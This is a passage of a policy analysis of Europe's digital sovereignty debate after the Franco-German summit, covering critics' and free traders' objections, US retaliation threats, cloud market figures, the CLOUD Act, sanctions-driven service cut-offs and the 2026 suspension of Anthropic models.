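The text only partly supports his criticism. The EU Member States never use the words "fundamental rights", and most of what they say about democracy concerns disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks. But they do write that digital sovereignty involves "setting and enforcing our own legal framework", and they ask for existing rules to be applied effectively. They make no commitment that anyone could check, such as more staff for regulators or a deadline for open cases. This matters because the GDPR is mostly enforced by national authorities,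 which are independent but rely on the signatory states for staff and money.

Leaving out fundamental rights had no legal effect, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still binds the governments when they apply EU law. Politically, it was badly timed, because the Commission proposed looser data rules the next day. In *Can Europe Build Digital Sovereignty While Safeguarding Its Rights Legacy?*, Manger and Mishra (2025) see the summit as the moment Europe moved beyond its role as the global benchmark for digital regulation.

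Hassel and Kitsch (2025), in *European Tech Sovereignty Requires Digital Leverage, Not Self-Sufficiency*, object that the summit focused on how much Europe can build when it should have focused on how much Europe controls. If Google and Amazon built most of Europe's new data centres, Europe would gain capacity but might well lose control.

### Who was heard

Civil society groups complained that they could attend but hardly speak. According to the Bundestag minutes, Rebecca Lenhard of the Greens had raised this six days earlier, when she asked how participants could influence the results. Jarzombek answered that the programme was too dense for workshops, partly because of what the French side wanted to include, and pointed to the side events. He rejected Lenhard's suggestion that the government had invited these groups only under public pressure. When Sonja Lemke of the Left party asked for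 the ratio of business to civil society guests, Jarzombek said there would be "significantly more" from business but gave no number.

The organisers made time for a series of company pitches, but Blankertz saw no room for disagreement or debate. A one-day conference can't let everyone speak, and speaking on stage doesn't necessarily influence a text that officials finished beforehand. Still, a critic on the start-up panel could at least have asked the founders whose cloud services they used.

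Participants in a Franco-German citizens' forum had also argued that digital sovereignty meant more than competitiveness. In the *Statement / Déclaration des Deutsch-Französischen Bürgerforums 2025 in Lille* (2025), they called for technology they could trust, protected rights and a real say. A year later, the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie found that critical voices were scarcely represented at the German government's Digital Summit either.

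### What the open-source groups asked for

The open-source associations did slightly better than the other groups, as they had one of the six exhibition pavilions, where they planned to present successful projects with the help of a magician. The day before the summit, their European umbrella organisation, APELL, published the *Declaration of Digital Independence* (2025), an open letter to Merz and Macron with more than 100 signatories. The signatories argued that Europe needs control over its technology to withstand economic pressure, attacks on democracy and even military aggression, and asked the two leaders to use the open-source industry to strengthen sovereignty and competitiveness.

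The first signatories included Dirk Schrödter, the digital minister of Schleswig-Holstein, who was moving 25,000 workplaces in the state's administration to open-source software. A minister and a state secretary from Thuringia also signed, as did members of the Bundestag and the European Parliament.

A second group of organisations had sent more detailed demands on 13 November. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* (2025), which it prepared with Mozilla and others, they called on governments to:

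- rewrite tender procedures that favour proprietary software, and count independence and total cost when comparing bids;
- pay for the development and maintenance of open-source AI, partly through an EU Sovereign Tech Fund;
- reserve publicly funded computing power for open-source and public-interest AI;
- open up non-sensitive public data to developers while protecting privacy;
- train public bodies and companies to use the results.

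The signatories included AlgorithmWatch and the Open Markets Institute, but also Mistral and Black Forest Labs, two of the start-ups that the governments were celebrating. The critics and the industry therefore partly overlap. Red Hat, owned by the American company IBM, also signed. These groups care more about the right to inspect, change and move the software than about the nationality of the firm that sells it.

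Wölbert argues in *Analysis of the Digital Sovereignty Summit* that open source played hardly any role in Berlin. That is fair to the closing speeches, in which neither leader mentioned the declaration of digital independence, according to Blankertz, but it understates the results, since France and Germany promised to use more open-source tools in their own offices. The larger demand, for changes to purchasing rules, remained unresolved. In June 2026, the Open Source Business Alliance's *Open Source und digitale Souveränität im EU Tech Sovereignty Package* still called for "open source first" requirements in the Commission's new proposals on cutting technological dependence.

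Open code doesn't by itself remove a hyperscaler's power. In 2015, Amazon began selling a cloud service based on Elasticsearch, a free search program. Elastic, the Dutch-registered company that developed most of the program, competed with Amazon's version and tightened the licence in 2021. Blankertz took part in a panel on this kind of problem in May 2026. re:publica's description of the panel, *The Limits of Openness in Europe's Digital Sovereignty Agenda* (2026), warns that open infrastructure is not a complete defence against the business methods of the largest companies.

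### What the critics want instead

Digital-rights and competition groups want the EU to enforce the laws it already has. AlgorithmWatch's *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty* argues that the EU tried to placate Washington by delaying competition and platform cases, and that this only encouraged the Trump administration to demand more. The signatories can point to the demands that followed each concession, but nobody knows what Trump would have done if the EU had been tougher.

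The anti-monopoly groups also want structural remedies, which change who owns what, for example by making a company sell a division. A competition authority worried about a takeover can instead let it go ahead in return for promises about conduct, which the authority then has to monitor. Blankertz and colleagues use two of Google's acquisitions to show why they distrust promises and forecasts.

In 2008 the Commission approved without conditions Google's purchase of DoubleClick, which supplied technology for placing online adverts. Its officials thought Google lacked the market power, and probably the incentive, to shut out competitors. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google 2.95 billion euros for favouring its own advertising technology. By then, many of the competitors that the decision might have protected were gone or much weaker.

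When Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, the Commission did ask for promises, and Google agreed to keep Fitbit's health data out of its advertising business for at least ten years and to preserve other companies' access to the data. But Fitbit's annual sales fell from 10.8 million devices in 2020 to 6.6 million in 2023, and Google launched its own watch, so the promises now protect access to data from a shrinking product. This doesn't prove that Google let Fitbit decline on purpose, since Fitbit also faced competition from Apple and cheaper Asian brands.

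According to SOMO's *Google to absorb a key player in cloud security*, the same groups drew on that lesson when they urged the Commission to investigate Google's 32-billion-dollar takeover of Wiz, an Israeli-American company whose software protects data on several competing clouds. The Commission cleared the deal without conditions in February 2026. Takeovers by the largest technology companies were also rising again. In *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree*, Çavuş counts at least 25 in 2025, up more than 30 percent.

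For the cloud, separation could mean barring a company that rents out computing power from also owning the dominant office software. Blankertz says only that this may need further exploration. She welcomes the Commission's investigations of cloud services but doubts that the Digital Markets Act, which is narrower than the EU's general ban on abusing a dominant position, can reverse the concentration on its own.

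Third, they want infrastructure that no single company owns, such as shared code and public computing capacity. Blankertz contrasts the talk of frontier AI with the most tangible Franco-German product at the summit, a text editor that got a promotional video. She suspects most citizens would find the editor more immediately useful. She warns that trying to catch up in frontier AI would further strengthen the large companies, because they have already shaped what AI research focuses on.

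### How far the governments' reply goes

The governments reply that rules have not produced European alternatives. Wildberger complained that Europe had been a customer and spectator for too long, and Macron warned of having the best rules and no companies. This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, but it is true. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the same three American companies still lead the European cloud market. Fining Google doesn't create another provider that a hospital could use to store its patient records.

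Most of the critics accept this. Participants at a 2025 conference on big technology companies, unconnected with the summit, agreed that regulation alone would not secure Europe's digital sovereignty and that Europe also had to build infrastructure, according to Forum New Economy. Digital Watch Observatory's *European Approaches to Digital Sovereignty* (2026) reports that many speakers at a 2026 discussion said much the same. The open-source groups were asking for public money and computing power, so the reply addresses a position that few of the critics hold.

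It also does not answer the argument about takeovers. If Europe builds another DeepMind and Google buys it, public money will have helped to improve an American product. And the rules' record partly reflects how little they were used. The Commission reviewed four of more than 250 acquisitions, which hardly tested what merger control could do.

The critics can show that weak enforcement helped Google, but not that strict enforcement would have created a European rival. DeepMind needed enormous amounts of computing power, and without Google's money it might have stayed small. Investors also put money into start-ups partly because a large company may buy them, and Europe has few buyers of that size. A ban on American takeovers would probably make it harder for European founders to raise money, unless governments or European companies replaced the lost investment.

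Some of the companies the summit was meant to help have also begun to worry about their opponents' power. In EuroStack's *Open Letter* (2026), representatives of the European technology industry told Merz and two of his ministers 100 days after the summit that a well-organised counter-lobby was gaining ground and could reverse the summit's course. The signatories would profit from the policy they were defending. But if they are right, a policy of supporting European suppliers without limiting the influence of the dominant ones may be reversed before it can work.

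## The objection from free traders and the United States

Digital-rights and open-source groups thought the summit left American companies too much power, but free-trade economists, business associations and the US government expect a preference for European suppliers to harm Europe itself. They think buyers would pay more for weaker products, companies that rely on cloud services and AI would fall behind, and trading partners would retaliate.

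### Higher prices and slower companies

Suppose an American provider offers a hospital a cloud service for one million euros a year, and a European one offers something similar for 1.2 million. If the rules make the hospital take the European offer, it has 200,000 euros a year less to spend on patients. The gap may also widen, since a supplier whose strongest rivals can't win the contract has less reason to keep its price down or improve its product.

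The loss at private companies could be much larger. Nearly every industry uses cloud services and AI, so worse tools would make carmakers, banks and logistics firms less productive. ITIF's *The Case Against the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) presents weak productivity growth as Europe's main economic problem and argues that protectionism would further slow the adoption of digital technology. ITIF is a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies.

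A rule for public purchasing doesn't by itself stop a carmaker from renting servers from Amazon, but Lescure also wanted a preference in regulation. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act leaves room for one. The act is the centrepiece of the Tech Sovereignty Package, which the Commission presented on 3 June 2026 to reduce technological dependence. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Commission could later require some private companies in essential sectors to assess the risks of their cloud providers, as public bodies would have to.

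Free traders also doubt that Europe can afford its own replacements. CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include regulators and large technology companies, compares the planned spending with the likely cost in *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (2025). The Commission wants to spend roughly 55 billion euros on digital leadership, while even supporters expect a complete set of European alternatives to cost 300 billion. CERRE concludes that the EU has to set priorities ruthlessly. ICLE, an American research centre, warns against withdrawing from the only source of computing power for frontier AI. It would rather the EU speed up permits for data centres, expand the power grid and deepen capital markets, which is close to what Merz wants.

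### What the estimates measure

The most alarming estimate is an annual loss of 3.6 percent of EU GDP, from a study of a draft EU security certificate for cloud services by ECIPE (2023), a free-trade institute in Brussels. *The Economic Impacts of the Proposed EUCS Exclusionary Requirements* explains that the draft would have kept non-European vendors out of the highest security level through rules on ownership, head offices, local staff and data storage. ECIPE assumed that European companies and public bodies would then miss productivity gains from the best services worldwide. It is unclear who paid for the study.

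In *EuroStack's Hypocrisy*, ECIPE restates the loss as 610 billion euros a year and uses it to argue against "Buy European" mandates. The European Parliament (2025) puts spending on foreign cloud and software vendors at about 264 billion euros a year, less than half that loss. The loss can exceed the spending because software supports work worth far more than the licence. But a loss this large would require much of the economy to give up foreign services without finding decent substitutes. Nobody in Berlin proposed an exclusion that broad, and the drafters had already removed the ownership requirements in 2024, after the Dutch and other governments objected.

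Two other studies give a figure of 1.2 trillion euros, but neither measures the cost of a European preference. *Breaking Barriers to Cloud Customer Choice* (Bauer, Dugo and Pandya, 2025) estimates what the EU could gain if customers could combine and change cloud providers more easily. The Open Cloud Coalition, whose members include Google, commissioned it from ECIPE. Implement Consulting Group's *European digital sovereignty*, made with Google Cloud, gives the figure as the possible gain from widespread use of AI. If a preference cost Europe 5 percent of that gain, the loss would be 60 billion euros, but the 5 percent would be a guess.

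Under the Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, officials would assign sensitive public cloud contracts to one of four levels. Propp (2026) explains in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* that European subsidiaries of American companies could meet most of the requirements for the lowest level. For the second, a provider would have to show that foreign governments can neither read the data nor switch off the service. The top two would generally exclude providers under foreign control.

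The Commission expects 70 percent of uses to need only the lowest level, 20 percent the second, 9 percent the third and 1 percent the fourth. It based these shares on talks with three public authorities, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. The Commission estimates the total cost at between 820 million and 4.4 billion euros, mostly for moving applications to sovereign clouds. A medium-sized town would pay about one million euros a year for five years, and a ministry about 3.5 million.

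These figures depend heavily on how many applications the authorities move. In an annex to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), officials calculate that it would cost 86.3 billion euros for about 6,400 essential organisations to move every application above the lowest level, which is 30 percent of all their applications. They call this "maximalist" and assume instead that the organisations would move only about 6 percent of all applications. If every application cost the same to move, this would still cost about 17 billion euros, so the officials must have changed other assumptions as well.

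The European Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks such calculations, rejected this one twice. In *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the board first found the ratios of benefits to costs "not plausible", then objected that the second draft left out transition costs and apparently overestimated the benefits. That draft itself described some of the assumptions that drove the results, including the extra price of sovereign services, as arbitrary. The board approved a third version in May 2026 but still wanted the transition costs properly shown in the total.

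The Commission also expects public authorities to save between 21 and 61 billion euros over ten years. Much of this would come from joint purchasing. Governments could buy American services jointly too, so free traders can fairly argue that this part of the savings is not a benefit of sovereignty.

ECIPE's estimate is far too high for the Act as proposed, and the Commission's is probably too low. Parliament and the member states aim to finish negotiating by the end of 2027, so the real cost is not yet known. It may be small because the Act may change little. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects the Act to preserve the status quo more than it helps European providers grow.

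### American threats and what followed

On 16 December 2025, four weeks after the Berlin summit, the Office of the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies and accused the EU and some member states of discriminating against American providers through lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives. If this continued, the United States would use "every tool at its disposal", including fees or restrictions on foreign services, according to MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025).

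TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers* lists the nine companies the office named: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify. Capgemini, Mistral, SAP and Siemens had all featured in the Berlin announcements. A Commission spokesperson answered that EU technology rules apply equally to all companies.

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in April that Washington and the European Commission were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever", as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). The Korea Times (2026) reported that he told Congress he hoped for "outcomes".

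The US response to the Tech Sovereignty Package was fairly mild. In May, before the package was published, US ambassador to the EU Andrew Puzder warned that protectionist measures would conflict with the transatlantic trade deal, under which the two sides are to remove non-tariff barriers. The Commission replied that the package was "about Europe" (Agence Europe, *European Commission warns Trump administration*, 2026). Two days after publication, Puzder argued that looser technology ties would weaken both sides against China (Kroet, *US raises concerns over EU tech sovereignty push, urges cooperation on China*, 2026). He also said that Europe was too far behind in AI to "catch up on its own" (Dawn, *Envoy warns EU to side with US in 'AI war' with China*).

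Fines and taxes drew much harsher reactions. In June, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped its digital services tax. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports a similar threat against EU countries that plan new digital services taxes. Germany could be among them if its coalition agrees on a platform levy.

On 23 July the Commission fined Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act. That day, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是"301调查"？* (冯, 2026), Greer complained that Google's fines now exceeded 2 percent of the EU budget, more than many member states pay in. A day later Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it finds unfair. DW explains that Trump has relied on this law since the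 Supreme Court ruled against his earlier worldwide tariffs.

By early December 2026 the Trade Representative did not appear to have formally opened that investigation. In a separate investigation, it found in late November that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, including the EU, harmed American commerce (USTR, 2026). It proposed a 15 percent tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). Because the finding concerns manufacturing, it isn't evidence of retaliation for digital policy, though the pressure on European exporters is similar.

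The United States has threatened much more than it has done. It did impose sanctions on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the EU's main platform laws, as Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* notes. Even without new tariffs, its threats have influenced European policy. According to the Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief* (2026), the Commission left an explicit "Buy European" mandate out of its sovereignty framework to avoid American retaliation.

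### Governments and companies that want open markets

France had pushed for a European industrial policy on cloud services for years before the summit, and Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark had resisted. The Atlantic Council reports that most member-state governments cited the lack of local alternatives and hesitated to discriminate against American companies. Propp writes that by 2026 most of the northern sceptics had joined France in looking for ways to strengthen European technology.

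France and Germany still disagree about the means. According to the Belfer Center, France wants a European preference, while Germany wants a more inclusive approach. The Dutch government recently blocked an American takeover of the company that runs the national digital identity system. It cited the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from US providers even when the data is stored abroad. The decision protected one sensitive system and left Dutch offices free to buy American products for other uses. Governments that want open markets can defend such decisions without accepting a general European preference.

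Many companies take a similar line. The day before the summit, about 20 start-up and technology associations from several countries asked for a European preference that would be "an incentive – not an obligation". Their statement, *From Ambition to Action* (European Tech Organisations, 2025), also calls full independence unrealistic and undesirable. Their restraint is notable because their members would gain from a stricter rule.

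eco's *European Summit on Digital Sovereignty* (2025) welcomes the Berlin declaration's rejection of protectionism. The German internet industry association wants flexible rules because companies in different industries will reach different conclusions about which suppliers they can trust. It supports a planned change to German law that would let public buyers consider digital sovereignty case by case.

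American associations object more strongly. CCIA Europe's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) says the Act would exclude trusted providers because of where they are headquartered. Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argue that the Commission confuses a supplier's nationality with the customer's control over a system. That is partly true, but good technical controls don't free an American company from its own government's orders. The three predict higher prices and slower innovation but give no figures.

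AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, accepts in its *Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) that worries about overdependence and disruption are legitimate, and asks how Europe can become more resilient without becoming less competitive. Canadian, Japanese and Australian technology associations joined American ones in asking EU governments to revise the Act.

### What the reply leaves standing

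Merz answers that dependence costs more than sovereignty, and software buyers have some evidence to support him. CIO Platform Nederland's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026) presents a study estimating that price rises for cloud services and software will cost Europe an extra 140 billion euros a year by 2030. The association represents large Dutch IT users, who have an interest in lower prices but not in selling European alternatives. The estimate is a forecast, and some of the increase may pay for better products.

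Free traders can accept the number and still conclude that if customers pay too much because they can't switch suppliers, the obvious remedy is to make switching easier and let every supplier compete for them. A preference for European suppliers adds competitors only if those suppliers become good enough to win contracts without it. Otherwise customers will still pay too much after moving from an American supplier to a European one.

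The governments also reply that they never wanted a closed market, and the Berlin declaration promises openness to partners who share Europe's values. The Act turns part of that promise into a rule by letting providers from certain "associated" countries qualify for the third level. Their home country must protect personal data adequately, and must not force providers to hand over protected non-personal data or interrupt services. Canadian or Japanese companies might meet these conditions, but American ones would probably fail the last because US sanctions can force them to cut off a customer.

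The charge of general protectionism is therefore weak against the Act, but stronger against the wider preference that Macron wanted. American companies have a stronger case when they complain of unequal treatment. Propp points out that foreign cloud companies can qualify for the highest security level of FedRAMP, the comparable American system, while the Act would close its top level to American providers.

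The reply is weakest on retaliation. Washington will judge the rules by what American companies lose, whatever the declaration says about openness. A retaliatory tariff would fall mainly on exporters such as winegrowers and carmakers, who gain nothing when a European cloud company wins a contract.

The benefit is uncertain too. According to Propp, OVHcloud has estimated that it needs 15 percent of Europe's public-sector purchasing to be closed to foreign competition to reach a competitive size. The Act's top two levels cover about 10 percent of uses. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one is a share of spending and the other a share of uses, and OVHcloud has an interest in a high figure. But if its estimate is right, public offices could pay more for sovereign services and still not get a European provider large enough to compete with Amazon.

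## Whether dependence on American suppliers can be used against Europe

Merz, Macron and most of their critics agree that Europe depends heavily on American technology, but they disagree about how dangerous this is. Heavy dependence can be harmless. Europe imports nearly all its coffee, but this gives foreign governments little leverage, because dozens of countries sell coffee and hospitals can run without it. Technology is a greater risk if someone abroad can withhold it, or read the data it holds, before the customer can replace it.

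### The cloud market

The market shares people usually quote come from Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70 percent of the European market. European providers have 15 percent, down from 29 percent in 2017, and smaller American and Asian companies have the rest. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to 61 billion euros. Together they earn about 9 billion euros a year, while American cloud companies invest about 10 billion in Europe every quarter.

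These figures cover infrastructure, such as rented computing power, storage and tools for building applications, but not finished programs such as Microsoft's office software. They also measure revenue, so a payroll system and a photo archive count equally if they cost the same. Some of the European providers partner with American ones, so 15 percent probably overstates how much of the market is independent of American companies.

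The same three companies also dominate the cloud market worldwide, with a 63 percent share in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*. Copenhagen Economics (2026) still used the 15 percent figure in a June 2026 brief on the cloud sector, but that figure predates the Berlin summit, so it can't show whether the summit changed anything.

### Where the 264 billion euros come from

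Four associations of corporate IT buyers, from Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands, told the summit that Europe's dependence in business software and cloud services was worth close to 264 billion euros a year. In Agence Europe's *Joint Declaration on Digital Strategic Autonomy and European Sovereignty*, they add that it could reach 500 billion by 2032, which is just the same sum growing by 10 percent a year.

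The estimate comes from Asterès' *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), a study commissioned by the French association Cigref. Asterès interviewed the heads of IT at six large French companies, who put their spending on cloud and software at about 2.2 percent of revenue. It assumed half that rate for small firms and arrived at 66 billion euros for French business, which it scaled up by GDP to 400 billion for the EU. The interviewees said 83 percent went to American companies, which makes about 330 billion. Asterès then estimated that 80 percent of the value was created in the United States, which leaves 264 billion.

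Asterès calls this last step the least certain. The step also means that 264 billion is not the amount European companies pay American suppliers, although people often describe it that way. Cigref's director, Henri d'Agrain, did so at a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026). The European Parliament's figure for spending on foreign vendors is evidently the same number.

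Six interviews are a small sample for a whole continent. Asterès checked the 400 billion against other estimates of the European market, which range from 300 to 550 billion. Applying the same percentages to those estimates gives about 200 to 365 billion, so the result is believable only as an order of magnitude.

Official statistics don't capture the full spending on American services, because American companies usually bill European customers through subsidiaries in Ireland or the Netherlands. France recorded only 2.4 billion euros of computer services imported directly from the United States, whereas Asterès estimates the true figure for cloud and software at 43 billion. D'Agrain told the deputies that the lack of reliable data was a more important finding than the 264 billion figure.

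The study covers only businesses, not the public offices that Merz and Macron wanted to equip. The Assemblée nationale examined those offices in a separate inquiry report. French ministries mostly get their specialised applications from French suppliers, but the underlying support software depends on three American companies, including Microsoft.

Some important dependencies cost Europe almost nothing, so they don't show up in spending figures. The US government funds a public database of software vulnerabilities that security teams everywhere use to decide what to repair first. *The struggle for digital sovereignty (II)* summarises an analysis by the Berlin think tank SWP that lists this database and American intelligence on hackers among Europe's weak points. In April 2025 the contract for running the database came within a day of lapsing before the US government extended it.

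### Data centres

On the day of the summit, AFP quoted figures from Borderstep, a Berlin research institute, that put data-centre capacity at 16 gigawatts in Europe, 48 in the United States and 38 in China. *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Rohleder, 2025) also gives forecasts for 2030 of 28, 95 and 64 gigawatts. Europe's capacity would grow quickly but fall further behind that of the United States.

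AFP called this computing capacity, but the institute measured the electrical power that the IT equipment can draw. A gigawatt of old servers does far less AI work than a gigawatt of new chips. Europe also has less data centre power capacity relative to the size of its economy, with 730 kilowatts per billion euros of GDP, compared with 1,700 in the United States and 2,100 in China (Bitkom, 2024). A newer Öko-Institut study used different data, from about 6,700 sites, and found that data centres consumed 247 terawatt-hours of electricity in the United States in 2025 and 86 in Europe, again a ratio of roughly three to one.

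However, data centre capacity is a poor measure of control. According to Bitkom's *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025), large international cloud providers are driving the growth in Germany, and they mostly rent space in other companies' buildings. A European company may therefore own a building while an American company runs the servers in it. Doubling Europe's capacity this way would shorten the wait for computing power but would not reduce dependence on American suppliers.

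### How the CLOUD Act works

The law that Europeans mention most often in this debate is the US CLOUD Act, which concerns access to data and grew out of a dispute with Microsoft. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. The company refused to hand them over, arguing that a US warrant didn't reach Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress settled the matter in the government's favour by passing the Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

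A demand under the act goes roughly like this:

1. Investigators in a criminal case find out which provider has the data. US courts must have jurisdiction over that provider. They have it over any American company, and they may have it over a foreign one that does enough business in the United States.
2. For the content of emails or files, the investigators usually need a warrant from a judge, who must see probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For basic account records, a subpoena can be enough.
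3. The order covers everything in the provider's "possession, custody, or control", whether the servers are in Virginia or Frankfurt.
4. The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. The act has a special procedure for conflicts with foreign law, but only for countries that have an agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia signed one, and the EU began negotiating in 2019. Without an agreement, the provider has to rely on an older principle under which judges weigh the interests of the other country.
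5. If the provider loses, it hands over the data. The court can forbid it to tell the customer.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order alone doesn't justify sending personal data out of the EU unless it rests on an international agreement. A provider that receives a US order for such data can therefore face penalties in the US for refusing or in the EU for complying.

Intelligence services use a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them target foreigners outside the United States. A court approves the general procedures without examining each target. D'Agrain called Section 702 the best-known example of legal and secret access to data and pointed out that China has a comparable law.

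On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's head of public and legal affairs in France, testified under oath before a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. The rapporteur asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened. Microsoft says it examines each demand for data, fights unfounded ones and tries to redirect investigators to the customer.

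The answer accurately described American law, and a lawyer from Amazon or Google would have had to say much the same, though campaigners treated it as a confession. Amazon reports that since it began counting in 2020, it has not disclosed to the US government any business or government customer's content from outside the United States. The documented risk from criminal investigations is therefore small. Outsiders cannot judge the risk from intelligence demands, because companies are allowed to publish only broad ranges for how many they receive.

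### What contracts, encryption and subsidiaries can prevent

Even if a contract obliges the provider to contest every order for data, warn the customer where the law allows it and keep the data in Europe, an American company must still obey an American court order, and the CLOUD Act applies wherever the servers are. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. The promise offers some protection, but Microsoft could lose the case, and customers could be without the services while it was being decided.

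Encryption protects data much better if the customer alone holds the keys. The provider can then hand over only scrambled files, and the CLOUD Act doesn't require it to be able to unscramble them. This works well for archives and backups, but badly for services that have to read the data, such as those that search emails or summarise documents. Some processors can shield data while processing it, but the customer then has to trust the chip maker, which is usually American too. Encryption also doesn't protect against a cut-off. If the service that stores a hospital's patient files is gone, the hospital can't open them even if it holds the only key.

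A European subsidiary of an American company has to obey European law, but if the parent can obtain the subsidiary's data, a US court will probably find that the parent controls it. Bleu and Delos offer more protection because Microsoft doesn't own them. Their owners do business in the United States, though, so an American court might still try to claim jurisdiction over them. The OVH case in Canada showed that having a head office in Europe doesn't prevent a foreign court from doing this.

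### The prosecutor's email

Unlike the CLOUD Act, which concerns access to data, American sanctions law forbids Americans and American companies to provide services to people on a sanctions list. Violations can be a crime.

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor, was the first person sanctioned. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

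Microsoft disputes what many people concluded from this. It says that it never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that the two were in contact throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The court kept its Microsoft services, but its prosecutor lost his account, and Microsoft's wording leaves open who closed it. The case remains a concern for a European ministry because, whoever closed the account, a US sanction cut off a senior official of an international body in the Netherlands from his email. In October 2025 Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk.

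A European email provider willing to ignore the sanctions would have kept Khan's account open, but many European companies aren't willing to do so. According to the same Associated Press report, Khan's bank accounts in Britain had been blocked. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who was sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that he had lost accounts with American companies such as Amazon and PayPal, and that European banks were also wary of him. Banks need access to dollars, so they often follow American sanctions that don't legally bind them.

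Providers also cut off customers under European pressure. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the company. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. It was an export control, which under American law can apply to foreigners in the United States as well as to customers abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

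Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, though CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not demanded a general shutdown. The company argued that it had no other way to comply, Fortune (2026) reported, and its less powerful Claude models stayed available. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records that the government lifted the order on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune. DW reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

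The European Commission said it was examining the consequences for European users and called the case another example of why Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* that Austria urged the EU to explore hosting the company. Servers in Austria would not have helped in June, because the order applied to Anthropic wherever its computers were. The company would have to leave American jurisdiction, and it might need an export licence to take its models with it.

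The case proves that Washington can take a leading AI model away from European customers in one evening, but not that it did so to put pressure on Europe. The stated reason was national security, and American customers lost access too. The next order could be more selective, though. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality. A provider with such controls could have cut off only its foreign customers.

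Ukraine is a better example of such pressure. In March 2025, while Washington was pushing Kyiv towards talks with Russia, it suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images from the American company Maxar. It restored access after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire. Ukraine was getting the images through a US government programme, so Washington was withdrawing aid more than breaching a commercial contract, but the same method would work on a paying customer.

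Cutting off a whole EU country would cost the United States far more than sanctioning one prosecutor, which cost Microsoft almost nothing. Asterès estimates that American companies earn about 330 billion euros a year from European businesses, and customers everywhere would start looking for other suppliers. The most likely targets are therefore individual people, companies or institutions, but a threat against a whole country could still influence its government even if few people expected Washington to carry it out.

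### Price rises and outages

Suppliers can exploit dependence without any help from a government. In the survey behind CIO Platform Nederland's cost forecast, 54 heads of IT reported that their cloud and software costs had risen by an average of 8.7 percent a year over three years, and by up to 51 percent when a contract came up for renewal. Only 23 percent saw measurable productivity benefits. Estimates of the wider effect on jobs are shaky. D'Agrain spoke in April of about 660,000 lost jobs, while the figure in the study published in summer was 1.4 million jobs that companies would not create.

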